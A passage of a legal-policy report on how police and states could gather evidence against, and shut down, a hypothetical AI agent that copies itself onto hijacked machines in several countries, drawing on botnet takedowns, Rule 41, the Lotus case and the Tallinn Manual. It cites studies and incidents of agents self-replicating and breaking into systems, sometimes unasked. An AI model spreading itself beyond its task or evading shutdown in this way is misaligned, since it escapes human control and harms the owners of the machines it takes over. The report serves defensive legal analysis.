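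The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, could eventually include countries that never joined the Budapest Convention. More than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but it takes effect only after 40 have ratified it. The UN's convention against corruption needed 30 ratifications and took two years to get them. The new treaty provides for preservation requests and mutual legal assistance on serious crimes, but it has no equivalent of the consent rule in Article 32 of the Budapest Convention.

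### Is data special?

Jennifer Daskal, an American lawyer, argued in *The Un-Territoriality of Data* (2015) that data undermines rules based on territory. Unlike a suitcase, data can be in several places at once, can move without its owner's knowledge, and is often controlled by a company in another country. If the law depends on location, whether police may read an email can depend on which data centre a load-balancing algorithm stored it in. Daskal would give more weight to the people involved and to whether a search interferes with another state's right to set its own privacy rules.

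Andrew Keane Woods, a law professor, argued in *Against Data Exceptionalism* (2016) that data raises no new jurisdictional problem. Data always sits on a physical machine in some country, and courts have dealt for centuries with assets that are easy to move or have no physical form, such as money, debts and patents. Several states may have a legitimate claim over the same asset, and judges resolve such conflicts through comity.

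Later events partly support both Daskal and Woods. Legislators agreed with Daskal that location was a poor test and replaced it with control. They took that test directly from older cases about paper documents, as Woods would have predicted.

Woods's argument also partly holds for a self-copying agent, because every copy runs on hardware that some country's police can physically access. But each police force can reach only the copies in its own country. Woods could answer that police forces cooperate for this purpose, though slow cooperation would weaken that answer.

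### Collecting evidence in the four-country example

Finnish police have the easiest job because the copy that attacked the clinic is on a machine in Finland. They can search the machine under Finnish law or ask its owner for access, and the owner is a victim with good reason to help. Within a day or two they could have the logs, the agent's instructions and a disk image containing the weights.

If the weights exactly match a public model, they may prove little, because anyone could have downloaded them. But if the operator had retrained the model, finding the same unusual weights on a computer in Germany would be strong evidence of who launched the agent.

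Each host's logs identify only the previous machine. On the route from the export example, Finnish police would therefore have to request logs in Texas and then in Canada before they could trace the agent to Germany. The Budapest Convention's committee found in 2014 that countries typically took six to 24 months to answer a request. At that rate, the two requests would take one to four years. The agents in the Palisade run covered a similar chain of four machines in under three hours.

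The companies in Texas and Canada are victims too, however, and Article 32 allows them to give their own logs to the Finnish police voluntarily. If neither company has wiped its machine, the police could have the evidence in days instead of years, which would help them more than any of the new treaties.

| Evidence | Route | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish police: logs and weights on the Finnish server | search or consent under Finnish law | a day or two |
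| Finnish police: logs in Texas or Canada | voluntary disclosure under Article 32 | days |
| Finnish police: the same, if the company refuses | mutual legal assistance | six to 24 months each |
| Finnish police: operator's records at a cloud provider in the EU | European Production Order | 10 days, or eight hours in an emergency |
| Finnish police: operator's own computer in Germany | European Investigation Order, the EU's general tool for gathering evidence | up to 30 days to decide and 90 to act |
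| Australian police: logs and weights on the Finnish server | voluntary disclosure, or mutual legal assistance | days, or six to 24 months |
| Australian police: operator's account with an American provider | agreement with the United States | no deadline in the CLOUD Act |
| Either force: copy in India | mutual legal assistance | six to 24 months or more |

Australian police would start with the clinic's logs, which point to Finland. They could ask Finland at once to preserve the evidence, and the Finnish company could send them its logs. The company could probably consent to sharing the weights too, but this is less clear because the file belongs to someone else. If the logs contain personal data, the company also needs a legal ground under the GDPR for sending them to Australia.

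Australia's agreement with the United States helps Australian police get only some of the evidence there. If the German operator had an account with an American cloud company, police could send that company an order for the account's records. They could not use the agreement to investigate the American developer. If they didn't know who the operator was, they would have to identify a particular account or address and adopt procedures to avoid targeting an American, which would be hard.

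All of these routes require a criminal investigation. If nobody told the agent to break in, there may turn out to have been no crime, but police can usually investigate a break-in before they know what anyone intended. The clinic can't use these routes in its own lawsuit. It could ask a US federal court to order the developer to produce documents, under a statute that allows this for people involved in proceedings abroad.

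### A machine that no provider runs

The control rule works only if somebody can fetch the data. Google could reassemble a customer's scattered files from California. In the four-country example, nobody can do that for the agent. The operator and the developer may have no password for the server in India. The Indian company controls its own machine, but it is not a provider and may do no business outside India, so only the Indian authorities, and not American or Finnish judges, can make it hand anything over. For an unauthorised copy on a stranger's machine, the server's location therefore matters as much as it did before the cloud cases.

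An exception arises if the operator kept a way to send instructions to the copies. A court could find that the operator controls them and order it to collect what they hold. An operator that told the agent to spread might well have built such a channel, but an agent that copied itself unasked would have had no reason to leave one. A Belgian court might fine the operator for launching an agent it could not recall, as one fined Skype, but the fine would not produce the logs.

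The television boxes in the Anthropic study would be even harder for police to deal with. Each box holds only a slice of a model, which is useless by itself, like one of Google's pieces. If the boxes were in fifteen homes, police would need fifteen searches, perhaps in several countries, to recover one working copy. The agent could have set up another copy elsewhere long before they finished.

Even a fully executed order for data leaves the agent running, because the police receive only a copy of the files. To stop the agent, someone has to disable the machine or remove the software from it.

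## How have police shut down software running in many countries?

No police force has had to shut down an AI agent that copied itself abroad, but several have shut down botnets. A botnet is a network of other people's computers that someone controls through malicious software (malware), usually without the owners noticing. A single botnet can include machines in more than a hundred countries.

Most botnet malware regularly contacts a server for instructions. If police take over the server, or the internet address that leads to it, the infected machines connect to a police server instead. Police can leave the requests unanswered, which cuts the malware off from its controller but leaves it on the machines. They can also command the malware to delete itself. That helps the victims more, but it changes files on other people's computers, many of them abroad.

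The machine counts in the table are estimates by the authorities or companies that took part.

| Operation | Countries that acted | Legal authority | Infected machines | Effect on machines abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac, 2010 | United States (Microsoft) | civil court order | hundreds of thousands | cut off from the controller |
| Bredolab, 2010 | Netherlands, Armenia | Dutch criminal investigation | 30 million | showed a warning to their owners |
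| Coreflood, 2011 | United States | civil court order and criminal warrants | over 2 million | cut off, but received no command to stop |
| Gameover Zeus, 2014 | United States and over ten others | civil and criminal court orders | 500,000 to 1 million | cut off |
| Retadup, 2019 | France, United States | French prosecutors' approval | over 850,000 | malware deleted |
| Emotet, 2021 | Netherlands, Germany, United States and five others | each country's own law | 1.6 million | cut off, malware later deleted |
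| Qakbot, 2023 | United States and six European countries | American warrants and each country's own law | over 700,000 | malware deleted |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | France, United States and others | French prosecutors; American warrants | 90,000 to 100,000 active each day | malware deleted only if their country agreed |
| Operation Endgame, since 2024 | varies by phase | each country's own law | several botnets | mostly cut off |
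| Sality, 2026 | United States, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania | seizure of domain names | over 15,000 | cut off |

### Bredolab and Coreflood

In October 2010, Dutch police took over 143 servers that ran Bredolab, a botnet that spread other malware. One Dutch company hosted all of them. The police used the servers to make infected computers open a web page with a warning and removal instructions when the owner next logged in. To do this, they ran a program on computers all over the world, apparently without asking the countries concerned. Dutch law had no specific rule on remote access by police until 2019.

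The man who ran Bredolab tried to take it back, then used 220,000 machines he still controlled to attack the hosting company. Armenian police arrested him within a day, and a court there later sentenced him to four years in prison. In 2024, hackers working for a Beijing company also tried unsuccessfully to stop the FBI from disrupting a network of more than 200,000 devices, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

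American authorities were more cautious in April 2011 with Coreflood, malware that stole banking details. The Justice Department brought a civil suit in Connecticut against 13 unnamed defendants and obtained criminal warrants to seize five servers and 29 domain names (internet addresses such as example.com). The judge let a non-profit run a substitute server, which sent infected machines a command to stop running the malware. The order covered only machines that reasonably appeared to be in the United States. Within ten days, the number of American machines contacting the server each day fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000.

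### Microsoft's lawsuits

A company can also disrupt a botnet without the police. In February 2010, Microsoft sued the unknown people behind the Waledac botnet, which sent huge amounts of spam, in a federal court in Virginia under hacking and trade mark law, among other grounds. The judge issued a temporary order without notifying the defendants, because they could have moved the botnet to new addresses. The order made VeriSign, which manages all .com names, switch off 277 domain names that Waledac used. No defendant appeared in court, and Microsoft later became the owner of the names.

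This method reaches further than most court orders. VeriSign is in Virginia, so an American judge can order it to switch off any .com name, even if the name's owner and all the infected machines are abroad. In 2011 Microsoft extended the method to hardware. A court order in its case against the spam botnet Rustock let it seize servers from hosting companies in several American cities, with federal marshals present. For the parts of Rustock outside the United States, it needed help from Dutch police and China's computer emergency team.

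The lack of notice can harm innocent people, because a judge who hears only one side of a case has little chance of spotting the problem in advance. In 2014 a court order gave Microsoft control of 23 domain names belonging to No-IP, a Nevada company that gives home users a fixed internet address, because criminals were among its customers. No-IP said the order cut off 1.8 million customers. Microsoft returned the names within days.

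### A botnet with no central server

Gameover Zeus, which stole more than 100 million dollars from bank accounts, was harder to disrupt because it ran on a peer-to-peer network, in which machines pass orders to each other and there is no main server to seize. In May and June 2014, security researchers working with the FBI altered the lists that infected machines kept of one another, so that the machines contacted substitute servers instead. A federal court in Pennsylvania had authorised this in a civil suit against the network's alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev. The substitute servers recorded each machine's address, and the authorities passed the addresses to internet providers and national computer emergency teams, which could warn the owners.

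The malware also had a reserve list of domain names, some ending in .ru. The American court had no power over Russia's domain registry, so it ordered large American internet providers to block the .ru names for their customers. Police in several other countries seized related servers on their territory. Bogachev stayed in Russia, and the United States has never been able to arrest him.

### What Rule 41 allows

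American police generally need a warrant to search a computer. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a federal judge could normally issue one only for property in the judge's own district, one of 94. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* explains that in 2013 a judge in Texas refused to let the government search a fraudster's computer remotely, partly because nobody knew where the computer was.

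In a letter that September, which the Justice Department (2020) later released, the department asked for a change. It argued that a large botnet investigation might need warrants in all 94 districts at once, which was impossible in practice. A committee of judges and lawyers narrowed the proposal, and the new rule took effect on 1 December 2016. A judge in any district where activities related to the crime may have occurred can now authorise remote searches in other districts, in two situations:

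- someone has used technical means to conceal where the computer is
- the investigation concerns illegal damage to computers, and the damaged computers are in five or more districts

Opponents said that such warrants would be too vague to satisfy the Constitution, that the government could choose a friendly judge, and that Congress should make a change this important. Two members of Congress introduced bills to block the amendment, without success. The committee replied that the amendment settled only which judge can hear a warrant application. Courts would still decide in each case whether the search was constitutional. The Justice Department defended searching victims' computers, saying police would typically do so to measure a botnet or free the machines from it.

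The amended rule does not mention foreign computers. It covers information "within or outside that district", which could include a server in Finland if read literally. But the Justice Department wrote in its letter that the amendment did not purport to authorise searches in foreign countries, citing the usual presumption against applying American law abroad. It added that if police searched a computer whose location was hidden and it turned out to be abroad, the warrant would have no effect there but would still help to show that the search was reasonable.

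That last point matters mainly when the computer belongs to an American, since the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches does not cover foreigners' property abroad. Rule 41 still does not authorize the FBI to search that property. Some searches have reached abroad by accident. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Colorado judge let the FBI send software to an unknown person who was making bomb threats, and the addresses the software reported suggested that the suspect was in Tehran.

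### Deleting malware worldwide

French police went much further than the Americans had in the Coreflood case. In 2019 the antivirus company Avast found that Retadup, a worm that used its victims' computers to produce cryptocurrency, took orders from a server in France and had a flaw that allowed it to be deleted remotely. With the approval of Paris prosecutors, the gendarmerie replaced the server with one that made every machine contacting it delete the worm. This removed Retadup from more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. The FBI took down a part of the system that was in the United States. Public accounts don't mention anyone asking Peru, which had the most victims, for permission.

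Criminals used Emotet to install ransomware and other malware. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over its servers. On one server, a foreign police agency that the FBI did not name replaced a file that infected machines downloaded as a routine update. Newman (2021), an FBI agent, explains in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* that the new file gave each machine a different encryption key and a list of police servers to contact, so the criminals could no longer reach the machines. Newman counted about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide, over 45,000 of them in the United States.

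Because foreign officers had changed the file on a server abroad, the FBI might not have needed a warrant. It applied for one anyway "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court treated the FBI and its partner as a joint venture, which could make American constitutional rules apply. The warrant covered only computers in the United States, but machines in other countries downloaded the same file. In April 2021, a German police file deleted Emotet from the machines that had received the file. Criminals rebuilt the botnet that November.

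In August 2023, the FBI redirected traffic from Qakbot, another botnet that ransomware gangs relied on, to FBI servers and made infected machines download an uninstaller. The Justice Department said this happened on computers "in the United States and elsewhere". More than 700,000 machines had been infected, over 200,000 of them in the United States. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Romania and Latvia took part in the operation, but machines in many other countries were infected too.

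No country is known to have formally protested when foreign police removed malware from its citizens' computers. That is some evidence that governments tolerate such operations, though few of them may have noticed. It does not establish that international law allows the practice.

### PlugX and the choice left to each state

PlugX is malware that hackers working for the Chinese government have used for espionage. One version was a worm that copied itself to USB flash drives and spread far beyond its targets. Its controllers seem to have abandoned the server that sent it commands, but the worm kept spreading. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the server's internet address for seven dollars. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that machines at 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries contacted it over the next six months, with 90,000 to 100,000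 addresses active on any day.

Aimé and Meslay of Sekoia found two ways to clean these machines. They could send PlugX's own self-delete command, which takes one reply from the server but does not clean infected flash drives. They could also send a new program that cleans the flash drive too, but they considered this very intrusive because it moves and deletes files on the drive.

Sekoia could have sent the deletion command to every machine that contacted its server, but Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* reports that it chose not to because of the legal problems. A private company that runs commands on strangers' computers risks breaking the same hacking laws as the criminals, in every country where those computers are located. Sekoia instead offered what it called "sovereign disinfection", in which each state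 would decide whether to have the machines on its territory cleaned. It built a website where officials could see the infected networks in their country and select which ones to clean.

Relatively few states took up the offer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 expressed interest in cleaning them, and ten went ahead, under the supervision of Paris prosecutors and the gendarmerie. The server sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 addresses. Even with the American machines described below, that is only about a tenth of the addresses active on a typical day.

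SC Magazine names France, Portugal, Slovakia, Austria, Croatia and Malta as the first countries where the cleaning took place. The Record lists Nigeria, India, Iran, Indonesia and the United States as having the most infections. Of those five, only the United States is known to have cleaned its machines. The other four may have objected, but they may instead have lacked a law that allowed the cleaning, an official with the authority to agree to it, or any interest in an old worm.

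To join the operation, the FBI obtained nine warrants under the new part of Rule 41, the first from a judge in Pennsylvania in August 2024. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* describes how it limited its actions to American computers. Working with French police, the FBI used the server to request each infected machine's internet address, and sent the deletion command only if the address was American. Legally, the FBI was seizing the malware as an instrument of the crime. The warrants lasted 14 days each, and the last expired in January 2025, after the operation had cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. Internet providers told the owners afterwards.

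The PlugX approach respected other states more than the Retadup approach did, but it cleaned far fewer machines. A state that did nothing kept its infections, and a worm that survives in one country can return to another on a flash drive. The PlugX approach was also slow, with the first cleaning in July 2024, ten months after Sekoia took over the address.

### Operation Endgame and the takedowns of 2026

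Since 2024, police have increasingly gone after many botnets at once. Operation Endgame, coordinated by Europol (the EU's police agency), began in May 2024 against six kinds of malware used to prepare ransomware attacks. Security MEA's *Europol Launches Largest Ever Operation Against Botnets* reports that the first phase included four arrests and action against more than 100 servers in ten countries and over 2,000 domain names. The police forces acted simultaneously, each on its own territory and under its own law, so that the criminals could not move to a server that was still running. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*, describes another phase in June 2026 against the malware networks SocGholish, Amadey and StealC.

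Police in the United States, Canada and Germany took down the infrastructure of four more botnets, including Kimwolf, in March 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026). Together the four had taken over more than three million devices, such as routers and web cameras.

The most relevant case for self-copying agents is probably Sality, a Russia-based botnet that first appeared in 2003. Like Gameover Zeus, it had no central server, and it spread by attaching itself to other programs without its controller's help. On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike cut off the infected machines by altering their lists of other machines. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that Sality accepted any machine that answered correctly as a member of the network, so the defenders could join it. Because of the way the botnet spread, its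 controller also could not update the old software to close this gap.

Reports of Sality's size differ because the figures measure different things. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) gives 11 million internet addresses since the beginning and up to a million machines at the peak. CrowdStrike says the botnet could still reach over 15,000 machines.

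The public legal steps in the Sality operation were modest. According to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, American agencies seized domain names in the United States, while Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against other domains in Europe. The announcements don't identify the legal authority for CrowdStrike's changes to machines elsewhere. CrowdStrike left the malware in place and warned that it was still active. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that officials did not name anyone behind the botnet and that Europol traced the police work back to 2017.

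In November 2026, Google and other companies, working with Japan's National Police Agency, announced that they had disrupted XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android devices in over 200 countries and territories (Slashdot, *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026)). The companies concluded that Videostrong, a Chinese maker of such devices, had deliberately built the malware into them. Google banned the manufacturer (Muncaster, *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet* (2026)). Anthropic's researchers ran a model on the same kind of cheap television boxes.

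In late summer the United States seized the domain names of two Chinese espionage systems, QScan and QTRouter, but takedowns often don't last. After the FBI disrupted a related Chinese botnet in 2023, a sister network more than doubled in size, according to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026). Private companies may also come to play a larger part, since the Trump administration decided in August 2026 to recruit private-sector hackers against cybercriminals, though its memo did not explain how it would choose targets.

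### Which copies of an agent have a controller

All these operations exploited the infected machines' dependence on something outside themselves, such as a server, a domain name or other infected machines. Whether police could do the same to a copy of an AI agent depends on where it gets its model and its instructions.

| Copy of the agent | Who could stop it from a distance | Effect |
|---|---|---|
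| uses the developer's model over the internet | the developer, by refusing its requests | the copy stops working |
| has its own weights on a rented machine | the cloud provider, by closing the account | the copy stops working |
| has its own weights on a hijacked machine, but takes orders or updates from the operator | the operator, or police who take over the channel | depends on what the copy accepts as an order |
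| has its own weights on a hijacked machine and contacts nobody | no one | the owner or local police have to remove it |

A copy that needs access to the developer's model is easier to stop than a botnet. A court or regulator in the developer's home country can deal with an identifiable company, which can cut off copies in every country at once without touching a foreign machine. Copies on rented machines are nearly as easy to stop, since the provider controls the hardware and its contract usually lets it suspend customers who break the law. But if the copies are with four providers in four countries, the authorities have to persuade each one.

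Copies of an agent that have their own weights on hijacked machines are much harder to stop, partly because they may have no controller. Cutting off a botnet usually works because the malware waits for orders. A machine infected with Sality, for example, receives no new malware once it is cut off. An agent like the one in the Palisade study carries its instructions with it, so it would keep working on the same task without contact with its operator. PlugX is a better comparison than Emotet because it kept spreading for years after its controllers had gone. The cleanup worked only because PlugX's makers had included a command to delete itself, which an agent's harness lacks unless somebody builds one in.

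Police might also have to be more intrusive. In most of the botnet operations, the infected machine contacted the police server for instructions. If a copy of an agent doesn't contact a server, police have to enter the machine themselves. The FBI has done this at least once. In 2021 it obtained a warrant to enter hundreds of computers in the United States that hackers had broken into through a flaw in Microsoft's email software, and it used the hackers' own access to delete what they had installed.

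However, an agent would probably have far fewer hosts than a botnet of home routers because of the hardware it needs. This would help the police, since it may be possible to contact the owners one by one, as internet providers and national computer emergency teams already do after takedowns. A company that learns an agent is using its expensive graphics processors has a strong reason to wipe the machine. This advantage would disappear if small models became able to copy themselves between television boxes.

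Botnet takedowns also suggest that preparation matters more than any single legal power. Police needed security companies that understood the malware, contacts in the countries with servers, and warrants ready for the same day. If an agent spread as fast as in the Palisade run, an investigation that started after the first complaint would probably fall behind, because the agent would keep making new copies while police prepared.

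### A takedown in the four-country example

All four copies have their own weights and run on hijacked machines. If the German operator told the agent to spread and kept a way to send it orders, German police could take over that channel and try to stop all four copies at once, as the FBI did with Qakbot. They would then face the choice that Sekoia left to each state. If the agent copied itself without being told to, there is probably no such channel, and each country would have to stop the copies within its own borders.

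In Texas, the police would not need the new part of Rule 41, because they know where the machine is and an ordinary warrant from a local judge is enough. The rule for damaged computers would not apply, because it requires computers in five districts and the only American copy is in one. It also requires an investigation into a damage offence, and it is doubtful that there was one if nobody intended the break-in. The police would not need a warrant if the company lets them in, or wipes the machine itself after saving the logs and the agent's instructions.

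The Finnish and Canadian companies can do the same. Finnish, German, Canadian, American and Australian police could coordinate through Europol, which already works with all of them. Timing matters because a copy that survives in one country could break into machines just cleaned in the others, unless their owners have also closed the security hole.

Police can remove a copy of the agent without knowing who launched it, so an unknown operator changes little. The copy in India is more likely to cause delay. If the owner of the Indian machine ignores the warnings and the Indian police are slow to act, the agent will keep running there even after the other countries have cleaned up their own machines.

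## May a state disable a copy on another state's territory?

Police in another country may be able to delete the Indian copy while the Indian police are still deciding what to do. Whether this is legal depends on international law, the rules that bind states in their dealings with each other. These rules come mostly from treaties and from custom, meaning general practice that states accept as law. A domestic warrant doesn't answer the question, because a judge in Sydney can make a search lawful in Australia but can't give permission on India's behalf.

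### The Lotus judgment

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas near the Greek island of Lesbos, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, its officer of the watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that only French courts could try him. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

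In 1927 the judges ruled for Turkey. They held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it, but that on its own territory it has wide freedom to apply its laws to events abroad. Turkey had tried Demons in Turkey over deaths on a Turkish ship, and the judges found no rule that forbade this. They added that a warship would break international law if, after such a collision, it sent an officer aboard the foreign vessel even to take evidence.

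Australia may therefore make it a crime to hack an Australian clinic from Finland, and may try the operator if he lands in Melbourne. It may not send officers to Finland to unplug the server. Governments still accept that ban, but they disagree about whether an officer in Canberra may disable the copy remotely.

### What the Tallinn experts agreed on

The fullest attempt at an answer is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), written by international lawyers whom NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence convened in Estonia. Jensen (2017), one of those lawyers, stresses that the manual expresses only their opinion of existing law. It includes only rules that every expert agreed to, and its commentary records their disagreements about what the rules mean. More than fifty states took part in meetings on the draft, but the manual does not bind them.

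Rule 11 restates the Lotus ban for computers. Eichensehr (2017) explains in *Data Extraterritoriality* that a state may enforce its law abroad only with the foreign government's valid consent or under a specific grant of authority in international law. The experts thought police act within their own territory when they read a website hosted abroad, or trick their way into a closed forum meant to be accessible from their country. Police who hack into a suspect's private computer abroad are enforcing the law abroad. Deleting an agent from a Finnish company's server is much more like hacking the suspect's computer.

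Eichensehr asks who must have "meant" the data to be accessible, which the Manual doesn't specify. This matters if a copy regularly contacts an outside server for instructions. An operator may have built the channel so that anyone with the right password could use it from anywhere, but the Finnish company never meant its machine to be open to anybody. The experts also found the law unclear when police can't tell which country a computer is in, as would often happen with an agent that keeps moving.

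Rule 4 forbids a state to violate another's sovereignty, its exclusive right to govern its own territory, through cyber operations. CCDCOE's *Scenario 05* sets out what the experts thought would count:

- officials act while physically present in the other country
- the operation causes physical damage or injury there
- it makes computers stop working
- it interferes with data or services that a government needs for its own functions, such as elections
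- it usurps such a function, for example by enforcing the law there

The experts could not agree on how badly a computer has to be affected. One proposal was that the owner must need to reinstall the operating system. By that measure, cleanly deleting an agent causes no damage, since the owner's machine works better afterward. But policing Finland is the Finnish government's job, and foreign police who delete a program there are doing that job in its place, even if they cause no damage.

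### Does an intrusion break the law by itself?

The Manual's experts unanimously treated sovereignty as a rule that a state can break, and by early 2023 CCDCOE listed sixteen states that shared this view, including Finland, Germany, Canada and Japan. France goes further than the Manual and objects to any unauthorised penetration of its systems by another state. The African Union's 2024 common position, made on behalf of 55 states, also sets no minimum level of harm. *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace* defends this stricter view by arguing that sovereignty includes the right to decide who may enter.

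Britain denies that a separate rule on territorial sovereignty exists for computer networks. Wright took this position in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, a 2018 speech he gave as Attorney General. The UK government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) argues that any ban on what states do must be clearly established in custom or a treaty, and that the general idea of sovereignty is too vague to supply one. In the UK's view, the main limit on operations short of force is the ban on intervention. A state intervenes when it coerces another state in matters that state is entitled to decide freely, for example by manipulating an election or attacking essential medical services. Removing an agent's copy from a private company's server doesn't obviously coerce anyone.

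Other governments take positions in between. The Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024) follows the Tallinn approach fairly closely. New Zealand does not think sovereignty prohibits every unauthorised intrusion, according to Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. Israel said in a 2020 statement, available through the Cyber Policy Portal, that it was unclear whether operations against computers abroad for purposes such as law enforcement violate sovereignty.

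| Position | Would it be unlawful for foreign police to delete a copy without consent? |
|---|---|
| France (2019), African Union (2024) | yes |
| EU and its member states (2024) | probably, because policing is a government function |
| New Zealand (2025) | depends on the operation |
| Israel (2020) | unclear |
| United Kingdom (2018, 2021, 2022) | apparently only if it amounts to coercion |

The British view would leave many hostile operations without any rule against them. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace (2017)* argues that states seldom reach the thresholds for intervention or the use of force, so sovereignty is usually the only rule their operations could break. It suggests that states hesitant to accept a sovereignty rule value the extra freedom to act. In the Hoover Institution's *“Defend Forward” and Sovereignty*, Goldsmith and Loomis doubt, as Britain does, that customary international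 law contains such a rule.

However, the British statement of 2021 doesn't cover policing abroad. A government could reject a general ban on remote intrusions and still accept the narrower and much older rule from the Lotus case, that its police may not enforce the law in another country. If Britain takes that position, its officers would need Finland's consent, as French officers would.

Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) report in *International law* that in United Nations talks between 2021 and 2025, states agreed that sovereignty applies to their conduct online and to equipment on their territory, but did not agree that violating it is unlawful in itself. India was among the states that stressed the importance of sovereignty. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, counts over 100 states that have published their views, alone or jointly.

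Governments' actions may matter as much as their published positions. Rosenberg (2023), in *Seizing the Means of Disruption*, argues that botnet takedowns show states beginning to disregard the limits on enforcement abroad. Repeated practice can change customary international law, but only if states believe the law allows what they are doing. In public announcements of past takedowns, states rarely claim a right to act without the other state's consent.

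### Consent

Consent is the simplest justification. If Finland agrees to let Australian police delete the copy, the police don't violate Finland's sovereignty as long as they stay within what it agreed to. International law doesn't require consent to take a particular form, so an email could be enough if it comes from someone with authority to speak for the state. French police relied on consent when they let each country choose whether to have PlugX removed from its machines.

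The Finnish company can't consent on Finland's behalf. Its permission can mean that the officers commit no hacking offence under Finnish law, but that is a separate problem. The company may, however, wipe its own server without anyone's permission, or hire an Australian security firm to do it. Persuading the owner is often quicker than having foreign officials act.

### Why countermeasures fit badly

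A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take in response to another state's breach. GCSP's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024) traces the term to a 1978 arbitration, where it was beginning to replace "reprisals". France had stopped an American airline from moving its Paris passengers to a smaller plane in London. The United States moved to bar some French flights in response, and the arbitrators accepted that it was entitled to do so.

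A state may take a countermeasure only if the other state has breached an obligation to it. The countermeasure must be aimed at that state, meant to make it comply, and proportionate to the injury. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and it must end when the breach ends. The EU also requires it to be reversible, which is hard to satisfy by deleting a copy. Isolating the server, or saving an image of the disk before removing the copy, would be easier to defend. Britain does not accept that a state must always give notice, since a warning could ruin a covert operation.

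The first condition is the main difficulty with an agent. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as the army or the police, but normally for a private actor's conduct only if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control", which CCDCOE takes to mean control over how an operation begins, proceeds and ends. An agent that copied itself unasked was not under its operator's control in that sense, let alone Germany's.

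A copy's acts are also not attributable to a state merely because the copy runs there. CCDCOE notes that an attack launched from a government's own network is not enough by itself to attribute the attack to that government. For example, if the agent had hijacked a server in an Indian ministry, India would be its victim.

*Scenario 05* describes an invented case in which hackers attack companies in State A, apparently from State B, which refuses to cooperate. State A's police enter computers in State B without permission and discover that two of State B's military officers took part. This helps State A, because a state is responsible for what its officers do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their orders. If the police had found only private hackers, State A could have been the only state to clearly violate international law, even if its suspicion was reasonable.

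In the Carnegie Endowment paper *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) expect agents to make such mistakes more likely. They argue that agents can produce false signals, and that existing frameworks assume a human-controlled actor whose intent investigators can trace to a state. States remain responsible for the operations they deploy, even if an agent escalates beyond its original parameters, but victims may find that responsibility much harder to prove. If the unknown operator in the four-country example turned out to be an intelligence service, its government would probably be responsible for the copying too, by analogy with the officer who exceeds his orders.

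The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports that scholars at a November 2025 workshop concluded that AI makes cyber operations faster, larger and harder to detect but not different in kind, so the existing rules still apply. Some of them thought the scale could soon exceed what states can handle. They were discussing military tools, though, which have a state behind them. The rules on attribution also apply to a private company's runaway agent, but they may leave no state responsible for what it did.

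### When must a state stop a copy on its territory?

A state can also commit a wrong by failing to act. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, regardless of who had laid them. The court described a general obligation of states not to knowingly let their territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Lawyers call the standard of care for this obligation due diligence.

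The EU and its member states accept that, online, a state has a legal duty to act once it knows, or ought to know, that someone is using machines on its territory to violate another state's rights. The state must take the appropriate measures that are reasonably available, but it doesn't have to succeed or monitor every network in advance. Finland's duty would probably start at the latest when Australia reports the copy and gives its address. Finland would then breach the duty if an official ignored the report for a week, provided the duty covers that kind of harm.

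That condition is not easy to meet. The duty protects the rights of states, but the victim here is a clinic. Lawyers also disagree about whether a private attacker can violate a state's sovereignty. The Tallinn Manual further requires serious adverse consequences for the other state, and a loss of 2 million euros at one clinic may not be enough. The case would be stronger if the agent were inside a national health system, like the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal.

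Britain does not accept that customary law imposes such a duty in cyberspace. The UN's voluntary norms include one that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts online. Britain argues that states would hardly have called this norm non-binding if they thought it was law, and that there is too little state practice to show that it is law. Gronke and Steinbrecher report that France, Japan and Thailand, among others, called it an obligation in the UN talks, and that Thailand and Egypt tied it to each state's capabilities. The final UN report recorded only that states had discussed the subject.

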